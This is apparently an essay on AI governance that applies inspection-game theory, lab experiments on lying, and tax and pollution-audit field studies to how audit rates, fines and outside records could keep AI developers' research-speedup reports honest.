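International safeguards, such as inspections to check whether a country is diverting nuclear material, work on this principle. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector announces its procedures beforehand, and find that under reasonable assumptions the inspected party then complies. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat announcing and committing to a strategy as natural for an inspector. An offender can hardly do the same, because it would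 have to announce its crime.

A commitment to audit is hard to sustain because, once every developer is honest, each audit costs $10 million and finds nothing, which gives a legislature looking for savings a reason to cut them. A law could require a minimum number of audits each year and have a lottery choose the reports, or the regulator could sign multi-year contracts with outside auditors. ARI's blueprint instead lets the regulator decide at the time whether to audit, as in Tsebelis's model.

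Leshem and Tabbach add that an enforcer sometimes does better by waiting than by committing to a rate of investigation in advance. Their example is an oil spill, where investigators can see how much damage a company has done before they decide how hard to investigate. A company that knows this may pollute less to attract less attention. Waiting works better when sanctions are low, because an announced rate of investigation then deters very little. This advantage mostly disappears for speedup reports, because a false report leaves no visible damage for investigators to respond to.

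### Audits that miss the lie

The game so far has assumed that an audit always exposes and proves a lie. If it does so only with probability b, the detection probability is bm, and the audit rate needed to deter the developer rises from G/F to G/(bF). With G = $500 million and b = 0.3, a $5 billion fine requires one audit for every three reports. A $1 billion fine would not deter the developer at any audit rate, because the expected penalty would be only $300 million even if the regulator audited every report. The smallest fine that could work is G/b, about $1.7 billion, and it would require auditing every report.

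| Fine | Audit rate needed if b = 1 | Audit rate needed if b = 0.3 | Audit rate needed if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | Impossible | Impossible |
| $5 billion | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| $10 billion | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| $20 billion | 2.5% | 8% | 25% |

Weak audits do even more damage when the regulator can't commit. An audit prevents the harm from a lie only with probability b, so the regulator is willing to audit only if developers lie at a rate of at least C/(bH). At b = 0.3 that is about 17%, up from 5% with perfect audits. If b fell below 5%, the regulator would never audit and every developer would lie, because an audit would cost more than the harm it would prevent on average, even if every report were false.

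An audit that exposes more lies can therefore be worth a much higher price. A $25 million audit that exposes 90% of lies would reduce lying to about 14%, compared with 17% for the $10 million audit that exposes 30%.

An audit can also wrongly find that an honest developer lied. *Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002) models both errors, with one probability that an inspection misses a violation and another that it raises a false alarm. If the regulator audits all reports at the same rate, false alarms raise the rate needed to deter lying, for the same reason that wrongful fines raised the break-even fine. If an audit has a 30% chance of catching a liar (b = 0.3) and a 10% chance of wrongly finding against an honest developer, it makes a fine only 20 percentage points more likely for the liar. At a fine of $5 billion, the regulator then has to audit half of all reports.

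### Which reports to audit

A regulator sees the reported figure before deciding whether to audit, so it need not audit all reports at the same rate. Economists first studied this kind of choice in lending. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, a borrower knows how well a project has done, and the lender can find out only by paying for an audit. The lender audits only borrowers who say they cannot pay, because they may be lying to avoid repayment, while a borrower who repays in full has no reason to lie. This arrangement closely resembles ordinary debt, with bankruptcy serving as the audit.

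Kim Border and Joel Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, studied auditors who can audit some reports at random. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, write that this literature generally finds that an efficient auditor sets the highest possible penalty for lying and none for telling the truth, and is more likely to audit reports that require the reporter to pay less.

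For speedup reports, the payment is the burden that the reported figure triggers. Suppose a developer's speedup can be 1×, 2× or 3×, and reporting these figures costs it $0, $250 million and $500 million in delays and safeguards. Suppose also that a developer that lies can lose at most $5 billion, including the burden it has already borne. Kaplow and Shavell's formula for the audit rate subtracts the reported figure's burden from both the highest burden and the maximum loss, then divides the first result by the second. The last column divides this rate by 0.3 for audits that expose only 30% of lies.

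| Reported speedup | Burden | Audit rate if audits are perfect | Audit rate if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $0 | 10% | 33% |
| 2× | $250 million | 5.3% | 17.5% |
| 3× | $500 million | 0% | 0% |

The inspector audits reports of 1× most often because a developer whose true speedup is 3× has the most to gain by filing one. It doesn't need to check whether reports of 3× are honest, since no developer would overstate its speedup to take on the heaviest burden. Insurers, by contrast, check the largest claims because claimants gain by overstating their losses. A securities regulator worried about companies exaggerating to investors would also check the highest reported speedups.

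Another advantage of auditing only low reports is that a developer that truthfully reports a 3× speedup can't be fined because of a false alarm, since its figure isn't audited. False alarms instead affect developers whose speedup really is low, and might lead some of them to overstate it. If one in three low reports is audited, with a 10% false-alarm rate and a $5 billion fine, a developer that honestly reports 1× faces an expected penalty of about $170 million. That is still less than the $250 million burden of claiming 2×.

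Several of the proposed laws would send examiners to the developers that report the highest speedups. Inspecting the safety of a developer that reports 3× may well be wise, but it doesn't show whether another developer's report of 1× is true. A regulator with one small team could easily spend all its time examining developers that had told the truth.

Some of these models also reward people whom an audit finds honest. Border and Sobel capped the reward, while Mookherjee and Png relied on people's dislike of risk to limit it. Suppose every developer that reports 1× pays a $10 million deposit, and the one in ten that the regulator audits gets $100 million back if the audit confirms its figure. Honest developers break even on average, while liars lose the deposit and risk the fine if audits catch every lie. If audits miss 70% of lies, however, a liar gets back $7 million on average, so the deposit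 costs it only $3 million.

All of these models assume that an audit finds the truth. Townsend's lender pays for an audit and learns exactly what the project earned. In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, an examination accurately establishes what a person did. An audit that produced a range as wide as METR's for Anthropic could not distinguish 2× from 3×, and auditing more reports in the same way would not help.

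### The most that an honest report can cost

Kaplow and Shavell focus on reduced sanctions for offenders who report themselves. In their simplest model, an offender confesses only if the certain payment for confessing, r, is no larger than ps, where p is the chance of being examined and s is the sanction for staying silent. Setting r equal to ps leaves the incentive to commit the act unchanged, but the authorities no longer need to examine anyone who confesses, and risk-averse offenders avoid an uncertain sanction.

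A high speedup is not an offence, but a developer that admits one has to accept any resulting burden, such as inspections, extra safeguards or a pause. It will tell the truth only if that burden is no larger than the expected penalty for hiding the speedup. Kaplow and Shavell prove the same condition for any number of possible reports: a person will report truthfully only if no false report would save them more than the expected sanction for making it.

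This limits what the government can ask of an honest developer. If the regulator audits a third of low reports, exposes 30% of the lies it audits and fines $5 billion, the expected penalty for lying is $500 million. If a month's pause costs the developer $250 million, the government can require a pause of at most two months after a truthful report. A six-month pause would cost $1.5 billion, so the developer would report a low speedup instead, and most likely there would be no pause. To deter a false report when the required pause is six months, the regulator would have to audit every low report.

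The algebra is the same as for the break-even fine, but that calculation takes the gain from understating as given. Here the government partly controls the gain, because it decides what happens to developers that report high figures. If it can't raise the fine or improve its audits, it can still get honest reports by requiring less of those developers.

Other consequences of a high report also count towards the ceiling. If the report leaked and competitors' reactions cost the developer $200 million, the government could impose only $300 million in burdens. If the high figure instead attracted new investment worth $200 million, the government could impose $700 million.

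A developer gains from understating its speedup only to the extent that a high report brings heavier burdens than a low one. A security requirement that cost every frontier developer $2 billion, whether its speedup was high or low, would give none of them a reason to misreport it. Governments could therefore impose their most expensive safeguards on all frontier developers and add only small burdens for those that report high speedups. However, developers with low speedups would then pay for safeguards they may not need.

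The ceiling applies separately to every possible lie, which limits the regulator when audits are imprecise. Suppose an audit can distinguish 3× from 1×, but not 3× from 2× or 2× from 1×. If reporting 3× brought a heavier burden than reporting 2×, developers at 3× could report 2× without being caught. The same is true of 2× and 1×. To get complete honesty, the regulator must therefore impose the same burden on all three, even though an audit would catch a developer at 3× that reported 1×. The regulator might do better to accept some lying. If developers at 3× report 2× and those at 2× report 1×, it can treat every report of 2× as 3×, though it can no longer tell developers at 2× from those at 1×.

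In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the threat of prison strengthens self-reporting without anyone going to prison, because everyone with something to confess does so. The threat is less attractive when examinations can raise false alarms, because all the guilty still confess and everyone the authorities punish for a false report is therefore innocent. Similarly, if fines deterred all developers from understating their speedups, the only developers fined would be honest ones with low speedups, which a court might find hard to accept.

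Kaplow and Shavell also discuss why people often fail to report their offences. The reduction for confessing may be too small, people may underestimate the risk or not realise what they have done, and some know they are unlikely to be caught. Developers may differ greatly in how likely they are to be caught. If one keeps its forecasts out of writing and so cuts an audit's chance of exposing it from 30% to 10%, the largest burden under which it would still report honestly falls from $500 million to about $170 million. With a burden of $400 million, that developer would report falsely, while developers that keep good records would report honestly.

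## Laboratory experiments on lying, detection and fines

In the models so far, a developer lies whenever it expects to profit from lying. If the detection probability were zero, every developer that could gain by understating its speedup would do so. Economists have tested this assumption on individuals by paying them to report something nobody else can see.

### Reports that nobody can check

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), in *Lies in disguise*, had students in Zurich roll a die in private and report the result. A student received one Swiss franc (about $0.80 at the time) for reporting a one, two francs for a two and so on up to five francs for a five, but nothing for a six. Only the first roll counted, but the experimenters stayed out of the room and invited the students to keep rolling, so nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied. But in a large group, honest students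 would report each number about one time in six, so lies show up as too many high payoffs and too few low ones.

| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 389 first-time participants | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Expected share if everyone is honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Students who reported a payoff of zero had presumably rolled a six and admitted it. A six comes up one time in six, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi multiplied the 6.4% of students who reported zero by six and estimated that about 39% of all the students were honest. By a similar calculation, at most 22% would have claimed five francs whatever they rolled.

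Other students lied but claimed less than the maximum, which explains why so many reported four francs. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that they wanted to disguise the lie. Some may also have wanted to avoid looking greedy. When 34 students could simply choose their payoff without having to lie, five took less than the maximum of five francs. A developer that wanted to look honest might likewise report a speedup of 1.5× rather than 1× when it believed the true figure was 2.5×.

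Similar experiments elsewhere have given much the same result. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies that used this design or a close relative, such as a private coin flip. The studies covered 44,390 people in 47 countries. They put all the reports on a scale where 0 is the average payoff of a fully honest group and 1 is the highest possible payoff. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a maximum payment of $1, participants took home an average of 62 cents, compared with 50 cents if everyone had been honest and $1 if everyone had claimed the maximum.

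The expected-penalty model predicts that participants would take the whole dollar, because they faced no penalty. Something other than a penalty must have restrained them, and it matters for regulation whether they disliked lying itself or only looking like liars.

To separate the two, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants privately drew a chip worth £4 or £10 and reported its value. When 10% of the chips were worth £10, about 39% of those who drew £4 claimed £10. When 60% were worth £10, about 67% did. The lie and the gain were the same in both cases, so people who cared only about being honest would have lied equally often. But a claim of £10 looks much less suspicious when most participants really did draw £10.

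In another experiment, a computer made the draw, and the experimenters could later compare the true number at each desk with the money taken from it. They did not know who had sat where, so they could not punish anyone. People still exaggerated significantly less than when the draw was entirely private.

A wish to look honest cannot explain all the evidence either. Abeler and colleagues show that if people cared only about looking honest, all participants would often give the same report, which never happened in the 90 studies. Only two of the explanations they considered fitted all the evidence, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest.

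If the people who prepare speedup reports have the same motives, they will be more tempted to report a falsely low figure while outsiders still think low speedups are common. The temptation should weaken as outsiders come to expect high speedups. A private forecast that an examiner might read could also discourage lying, even if the examiner had little power to punish it.

### Fines and audit probabilities

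A direct test of Becker's model has to vary the fine and the chance of detection separately. *Essays in Behavorial and Experimental Economics* reports one such experiment, which Laske ran online with Saccardo and Gneezy. Each sender saw the result of a ten-sided die and reported it, truthfully or not, to another participant, the receiver, who then chose a number. The sender earned $5 if the receiver chose the true number and $15 if not, on top of a $10 fee. If the receiver believed the message, the sender therefore earned $10 more by lying, at the receiver's expense.

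The experimenters told most senders that they might audit the message and would fine a liar either $12.50 or $25, half or all of the liar's earnings. Each sender in the main experiment faced only one fine and one audit probability, and each group had about 150 senders.

| Audit probability | Expected penalty with a $12.50 fine | Senders who lied | Expected penalty with a $25 fine | Senders who lied |
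|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.63 | 31.5% | $1.25 | 24.7% |
| 10% | $1.25 | 33.1% | $2.50 | 19.5% |
| 25% | $3.13 | 34.0% | $6.25 | 22.8% |
| 50% | $6.25 | 34.2% | $12.50 | 23.0% |

With the same expected penalty of $6.25, 34% of senders lied when the fine was small and audits were common, while 23% lied when the fine was large and audits were half as common. Fewer senders also lied under the larger fine when the expected penalty was $1.25, but that difference could be due to chance. Raising the audit probability from 5% to 50% had no detectable effect on lying at either fine.

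The overall level of lying doesn't fit the model either. Only the 50% chance of a $25 fine made lying unprofitable for a risk-neutral sender who expected the receiver to believe the message. Such senders should have lied under the other seven combinations but not under that one. But most senders told the truth under every combination, and lying was at least as common with a 50% chance of the $25 fine as with a 25% chance.

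Even a weak threat greatly reduced lying. Without audits, 52% of senders lied. A 5% chance of the smaller fine cut this to 32%, although it cost a liar only 63 cents on average. Perhaps the mention of audits reminded senders that lying was wrong, or many of them were close to indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Senders who knew only that a liar would lose some of the money lied about as often as those who knew the exact fine, so a regulator might gain little by keeping its penalties vague.

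Senders paid much more attention to the audit probability when they could compare several. In a version where each sender chose a message for each of the four probabilities, lying with the $25 fine fell from 20% at a 5% audit probability to 3% at 50%. Laske also describes a repeated game in which participants learned after every round whether they had been audited. They ignored the audit probability at first but responded to it over time. Laske's explanation is that people can easily judge whether $25 is a lot to lose, but find it hard to judge a 10% chance on its own.

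Earlier experiments on tax reporting also compared audits with fines. Participants typically declare an income to the experimenter, who audits some declarations and fines those caught evading tax. The results in Laske's review conflict. Friedland, Maital and Rutenberg (1978) found that fines deterred evasion more than audits did, while Friedland (1982) and Webley (1987) found the opposite. In two more recent studies of other kinds of misconduct, combinations of detection probability and fine with the same expected penalty worked about equally well. Many of these experiments let participants compare probabilities or gain experience of audits, which may be why those participants responded to audits more than Laske's senders did.

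A government therefore can't assume that a 5% chance of a $40 billion fine and a 50% chance of a $4 billion fine would deter a developer equally. These experiments don't show which would work better. Like Laske's inexperienced senders, a developer filing its first report would have no record of past enforcement to learn from. But its lawyers would compare the possible outcomes before it filed, and Laske's senders did respond to the audit probability when they could make such comparisons.

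### Larger stakes

The largest payoff in the meta-analysis by Abeler and colleagues was about $50, while the hypothetical developer in the earlier examples gains $2 billion. Within the range they studied, the size of the payoff made almost no difference to how much people lied. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had also found no significant change when they tripled the payments. If this held at any scale, even very large gains would not make a developer less honest.

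Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, paid students in San Diego $1, $5, $20 or $50 for reporting that they had rolled a five. Higher payments did not increase lying, but the researchers suspected that some students feared the experimenters could discover the true roll, and feared it more when $50 was at stake. They designed a "mind game" in which a student thought of a number, rolled the die and reported whether the two matched. Nobody else could discover what number the student had thought of. Students lied more in this game than in the first at every payment, and lying increased with the payment.

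Kajackaite and Gneezy conclude that many people dislike lying but will lie once the gain exceeds that dislike. This weakens the meta-analysis's reassuring result on stakes, which they note depends largely on their own data. Fear of exposure may have hidden the effect of larger payments.

Becker's model can include such a price. If a developer would give up L dollars to avoid lying, a fine F deters it when pF + L ≥ G, and the break-even fine becomes (G − L)/p. Suppose the gain G is $2 billion, the detection probability p is 5% and L is $10 million. The break-even fine then falls only from $40 billion to $39.8 billion, even though an L that large would stop almost anyone from lying about a die roll.

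However, the person who signs the report doesn't receive the whole $2 billion. An executive who owns 0.1% of the company would gain about $2 million from the lie, and would refuse to sign if they wouldn't lie for less than $5 million. Personal honesty could then stop a lie that was very profitable for the company. The company might respond by offering the executive more or by giving the job to someone less scrupulous. Abeler and colleagues warn that any policy that relies on voluntary honesty has to allow for the least honest people choosing to take part.

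An experiment by Gibson and colleagues (2013), which Kajackaite and Gneezy describe, came closer to a corporate setting. Participants played chief executives reporting their company's earnings. A false report always paid 1.5 francs, while an honest one paid between 0.3 and 1.5 francs. As the gain from lying grew, the share who lied rose from 18% to 79%. But the experimenters had told participants that false reports were legal, which probably increased lying. A speedup law would make a knowingly false report illegal, though a developer might persuade itself that the lowest defensible estimate was not false.

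### Decisions made in groups

A speedup report would also be the work of many people. *I Lie?* (Kocher, Schudy and Spantig, 2018) compared how people reported alone and in groups, and found that they lied much more in groups, mainly because they could talk to each other. The experiment had 273 participants, according to *Liar, liar, pants on fire! Groups lie more than individuals*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. In their conversations, group members came up with more arguments for lying than for honesty, and came to see honesty as less binding. The effect was just as strong when members did not share the profits of a lie, so a wish to earn more for the group doesn't explain it.

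Staff preparing a speedup report would have better arguments than people discussing a game, because METR acknowledged reasons to doubt a high estimate, such as unusually slow progress in the comparison years. They could use those reasons to lower their estimate from 2.5× to 1.5× without anyone proposing a lie.

Groups in companies also differ from those in the experiment in ways that could discourage lying. An employee who disagrees with the reported figure can complain to a regulator, and may leave for a competitor and talk about it there. The more people who know the true estimate, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. Conversation might therefore make a lie riskier as well as making the group more willing to tell it, and the experiment measured only the willingness.

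Reporting every quarter could make people more comfortable with lying, but the evidence is mixed. When 111 of Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's participants took part in a second session, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%, compared with the third expected if everyone were honest. In Abeler and colleagues' 90 studies, however, people who reported repeatedly claimed somewhat less. Neither result shows how a company would behave over several years.

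The experiments probably make honesty look easier than it would be for a developer. People who roll a three know that any other answer is a lie. Abeler and colleagues point out that real situations often give people room to be vague, leave things out, or find a story that lets them misreport and still think of themselves as honest. Speedup estimates are uncertain enough to give a developer a lot of room to do these things.

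If a developer also kept its best estimate out of writing, its executives would be much like players of the mind game, because the truth would exist only in their heads. Regulators could make this harder by requiring research staff to record a dated estimate before management decides what to report. The record would not prove that the estimate was right, but an examiner could compare it with the reported figure.

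## Field experiments that varied audits and outside records

Tax authorities have long been able to compare what people report with records from employers, which show wages, and from banks, which show interest. A few authorities have also let researchers choose at random whom to audit or threaten with an audit. The people and firms in these experiments were reporting their own finances to a government that could fine them, so their position was more like a developer's than a student's is when reporting a die roll.

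### Income that nobody else reports

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) ran the best-known of these experiments on a nationally representative sample of over 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves, telling some that an audit was certain and others that the chance was 50%.

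Auditors usually pick people they suspect, so ordinary audits are a poor measure of how much everyone else evades. The random audits avoided this problem. An earlier version of the study, also called *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, put evasion at 0.3% of the income that a third party such as an employer or bank also reported, and at 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. The published article's figures differ somewhat but show the same contrast.

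Someone other than the taxpayer reported about 95% of all income, which made Danes look very honest overall. By the earlier version's figures, they hid only about 2% of their income. But nearly nine-tenths of the hidden income came from the 5% that nobody else reported.

The same tax authority and the same penalties applied to both kinds of income, but the authority could find lies about one more easily than lies about the other. If a Dane leaves out part of her salary, a computer can flag the mismatch with her employer's figure, so her chance of detection is close to 100%, however rarely the authority audits people like her. This also explains part of the puzzle about low American penalties. Polinsky and Shavell's estimate that a dollar of underpaid tax cost about two cents uses the audit rate as the detection probability, which is far too low for wages.

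Still, nobody assigned second sources at random. People with a lot of self-reported income are often self-employed and may differ from employees in other ways. The 37% may also be too low, since auditors will miss some cash payments that left no receipt.

A developer's research speedup is like income that has no outside record, and is probably harder to check than most such income. When a plumber hides a job, he and the customer both know what he was paid, but there is no figure for a speedup until the developer's staff estimate it. In Denmark, people still declared most of their self-reported income, which is a reason to expect some honesty from developers, but we can't use it to predict how much.

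The second year of the experiment tested the effects of earlier audits and of letters threatening new ones. People whom the authority had audited the year before declared more self-reported income than those it had not audited. The letters also raised self-reported income, and the letter promising a certain audit raised it more than the one giving a 50% chance. Since the fine stayed the same, the letters isolate the effect of the perceived audit probability. These taxpayers responded to the audit probability, which Laske's senders mostly ignored.

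In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm report a laboratory experiment in which audits that uncovered much of the undeclared income made people more honest afterwards, while ineffective audits made them less honest. Similarly, a developer whose false figure passed a first audit would have reason to expect the next audit to miss one too.

### When the threat of an audit lowers the report

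An earlier American experiment produced a result that the simple model does not predict. In January 1995, Minnesota's revenue department wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers (Coleman 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*). The letter said that the department would closely examine the state and federal returns they were about to file, and might review earlier years if it found irregularities. The researchers compared the change in the recipients' reported income and tax from 1993 to 1994 with the change in a control group that got no letter.

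They divided people into three income bands, with cut-offs at $10,000 and $100,000. They also separated those with business or farm income who paid estimated tax during the year, because no employer withholds tax on such income and it is easier to hide.

Low- and middle-income taxpayers reported more income and paid more tax after receiving the letter. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) puts the effect at 2.1% for middle-income people who were not self-employed and 8% for those who were. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod) reports that the effect could have been due to chance for people who had no self-employment or farm income and paid no estimated tax. As in Denmark, the threat had the most effect on taxpayers with more opportunity to evade.

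High-income taxpayers' reported tax liability, by contrast, "fell sharply" relative to the control group, according to *Tax Systems* (Slemrod 2002). Slemrod suggests that these taxpayers may have taken the letter as the start of a long negotiation, with the tax return as their opening bid. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod 1998) proposes a model of audits as negotiations to explain the result.

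The same idea applies to speedups. Suppose an examiner estimates 2.2× and tends to settle halfway between that estimate and the developer's figure. A developer that reports 2× ends up with 2.1×, and one that reports 1.2× ends up with 1.7×. A developer that expected no examination might report 2× to avoid attracting attention. Once an examination is certain, that reason is gone, and the developer does better by reporting a lower figure. Reporting low works only if the true figure is open to argument and an absurdly low report carries no penalty. The first condition clearly holds for speedups. Whether the second holds depends on how well the government can prove that the developer didn't believe its own figure.

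The size of the Minnesota effect is doubtful, though. In the 1996 state report, Coleman describes the same group's response as mixed, with some reporting more and some less, and calls the net effect on taxes "slight". Rich people's incomes also vary widely from year to year, and the sample was small. The designers had calculated that they needed about 700 people for a good chance of detecting a 10% change, but the 1,724 letters were spread over six groups. Wealthy recipients may also have responded to the letter by seeing an accountant, who found them legitimate deductions. Coleman found little effect on the use of tax preparers, but many of the wealthy may already have had one.

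Even a mixed response is a reason to worry about speedup reports, because a frontier developer is more like a wealthy taxpayer with lawyers than a salaried employee.

### An information trail between firms

Pomeranz used Chile's value-added tax (VAT) to test whether outside records make firms honest before anyone audits them. A Chilean firm pays 19% of the difference between its sales and its purchases, so a firm that buys supplies wants a receipt to lower its own tax. That receipt also documents the supplier's sale. The buyer would like to overstate the price and the seller would like to understate it, so they gain nothing overall by agreeing on a false one. The paper trail ends at sales to consumers, who can't deduct their purchases and so don't need a receipt.

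In the first experiment, the tax authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms. The letter said the authority had selected them for analysis and could call them in for an audit if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms received no letter and served as the control group. Median VAT payments among the recipients rose by about 12% at first, then returned to the control group's level over about 15 months. A letter about the social value of paying tax had little effect, and a letter about the authority's website had none, so the threat of an audit seems to have caused the increase.

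Pomeranz then looked at which figures the firms had changed. For firms that sold to both consumers and other firms, the table shows the increase in the chance of declaring more than in the same month a year earlier.

| Item on the tax return | Does another firm have a record? | Effect of the letter (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to consumers | No | 1.33 |
| Sales to other firms | Yes | 0.12 (could be chance) |
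| Purchases | Yes | 0.16 (could be chance) |

Pomeranz explains the smaller response by arguing that firms had already been more honest about transactions that another firm also recorded, because they knew an auditor could check them, and so had less to correct. Otherwise, the threat of an audit should have had more effect on these figures, since an audit exposes a false figure more easily when another firm has a record of the transaction. The comparison is between figures on the same firm's return, so differences in honesty between firms can't explain the result. It does assume that firms didn't think the letter was aimed at their retail sales, and Pomeranz found no sign that they would when she interviewed firms before the mailing.

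A second experiment tested the mechanism more directly. The authority picked 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms whose returns looked suspicious, and warned a random half of them that an audit was coming. Because of delays and an earthquake, it audited only about 27% of the firms, but the audited firms' books identified 2,829 suppliers and customers. Suppliers of the warned firms became about 4 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, compared with suppliers of the unwarned firms. Customers showed no such change. This is what one would expect if the warned firms began to insist on receipts for what they bought.

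The suspicious firms had been subject to VAT all along, but its paper trail had not kept them honest, probably because they correctly expected that nobody would check it. Outside records therefore need some real prospect of an audit to deter misreporting. Where that prospect exists, the records can prevent much of the misreporting in advance, so additional audits add little.

The records were also useful because the buyer had its own reason to keep them accurate. A cloud company's bills might show how much computing power a developer used, but the company has no stake in how fast the developer's research is going and no way of knowing.

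### Auditors whom the polluter pays

ARI would let the regulator send in accredited private verifiers instead of doing the checking itself. The Indian state of Gujarat has used private auditors to check industrial pollution since the 1990s. Plants chose their auditors and paid them directly, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

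Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest ones.

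In the inspection game, b is the chance that an audit exposes a violation. The Gujarat experiment raised b without higher fines or more audits. If every violation that the old auditors reported was real, they exposed at most 7 of every 59, or about 12%. Cutting the missed violations by 80% would raise b to about 82%. For a developer that gains $500 million from a lie and is audited every quarter, the smallest fine that could deter it would fall from about $4.2 billion to about $0.6 billion.

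The researchers changed the assignment, the pay and the repeat checks together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. The repeat checks would be the hardest to copy for AI developers, because two honest estimates of a developer's speedup could differ much more than two readings taken from the same chimney a few weeks apart, which should be close. A bonus for accuracy also wouldn't help unless someone knew the true speedup.

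### Twice as many inspections

Duflo and colleagues also tested more frequent inspections as a remedy for low detection. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports an experiment with 960 plants in Gujarat. The state regulator roughly doubled its inspections of half the plants, which were selected at random rather than by the regulator.

Doubling the inspections raised the plants' compliance only slightly. The main reason seems to be that the regulator kept its serious penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme polluters. More inspections therefore added little to the expected penalty for a plant moderately over the limit.

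The random inspections also found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose. The regulator had some idea which plants were dirtiest and concentrated its inspections heavily on them. The researchers estimated that, under the regulator's own choices, half of the plants could expect less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might get ten. They calculated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

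In Gujarat, the regulator's knowledge of whom to suspect was valuable. This complicates the case for choosing speedup audits by lottery, because a lottery ignores that knowledge. A new regulator of AI developers might have much less of it, in which case it would lose little by using a lottery. It could also combine the two approaches, with a guaranteed minimum of auditing for every developer and further audits where it had grounds for doubt.

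The Gujarat result is more discouraging for penalties. If a government were willing to impose its largest fine only on a developer that reported a 1× speedup while internally forecasting 4×, auditing everyone twice as often would not deter a developer from reporting 1.5× instead of 2×.

### From many small firms to a few large ones

Very few of the people and firms in these experiments resembled a frontier developer. Pomeranz's study left out very large firms, and about three-quarters of those it included had sales of under $100,000 a year. Their average VAT bill was about $500 a month. These experiments don't show how a company would respond if a false report were worth billions of dollars.

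Size might make a company more honest. Larger firms in the Chilean sample responded less to the letter, which may mean that they were evading less, though Pomeranz attributes much of the difference to retail making up a smaller share of their sales. A VoxDev review describes a related theory, by Kleven and others, that a firm finds it harder to hide its activities as more employees and business partners learn of them. But this theory applies best to facts that many people see in the ordinary course of business, such as wages and invoices. A developer may have thousands of employees, of whom no more than a dozen know how large its managers believe the speedup to be.

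The threat letters would also be much less effective against AI developers. The Chilean authority raised the perceived risk of an audit without conducting more audits, and Pomeranz doubts that an authority could do this indefinitely. Five developers with experienced lawyers would soon know how many examiners the regulator had and what those examiners could prove.

Gujarat's reform relied on a pool of auditors who could serve any plant and did not depend on one client. Few people outside the developers understand frontier AI research well enough to audit it, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or hope to. Paying auditors from a central fund would keep developers from pressuring them through fees, but auditors who hoped to work for a developer would still have a reason to please it.

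Finally, the experiments measured averages over hundreds or thousands of people. A tax authority can be satisfied with a letter that raises payments by 8% overall, even if some recipients respond by reporting less. A regulator with five developers can't rely on an average improvement, because the developer that reports less may be the one with the highest speedup.

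## How often corporate misreporting is caught and what it costs

Large companies have more to gain from a false report than most of the taxpayers and firms in the field experiments, but nobody audits them at random. Court records and regulators' files contain only discovered violations. If prosecutors uncover ten accounting frauds in a year, companies may have committed eleven or a hundred. Researchers therefore must infer the detection probability p from indirect evidence about the frauds nobody found.

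### Accounting fraud after Arthur Andersen

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to study how often corporate fraud is caught. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. The firm collapsed because of an accounting scandal that broke late that year at one of its clients, the energy company Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for existing fraud. Journalists were also looking for similar frauds, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

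The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. It counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. When the misconduct began, the companies could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it can't have deterred them.

This comparison gives an estimate of p if both groups were equally likely to have committed fraud and the scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients. Their discovery rate then equals the true rate of fraud, and dividing the other companies' discovery rate by it gives p, the probability of detection in normal times. For restatements, in which a company corrects its earlier accounts, the published totals imply discovery rates of about 14% for former Andersen clients and 5% for the others. Dividing the unrounded rates gives an estimate of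 34%.

| Type of misconduct | Cases in both groups | Estimated detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| All securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Cases in the SEC's accounting enforcement releases | 59 | 52% |

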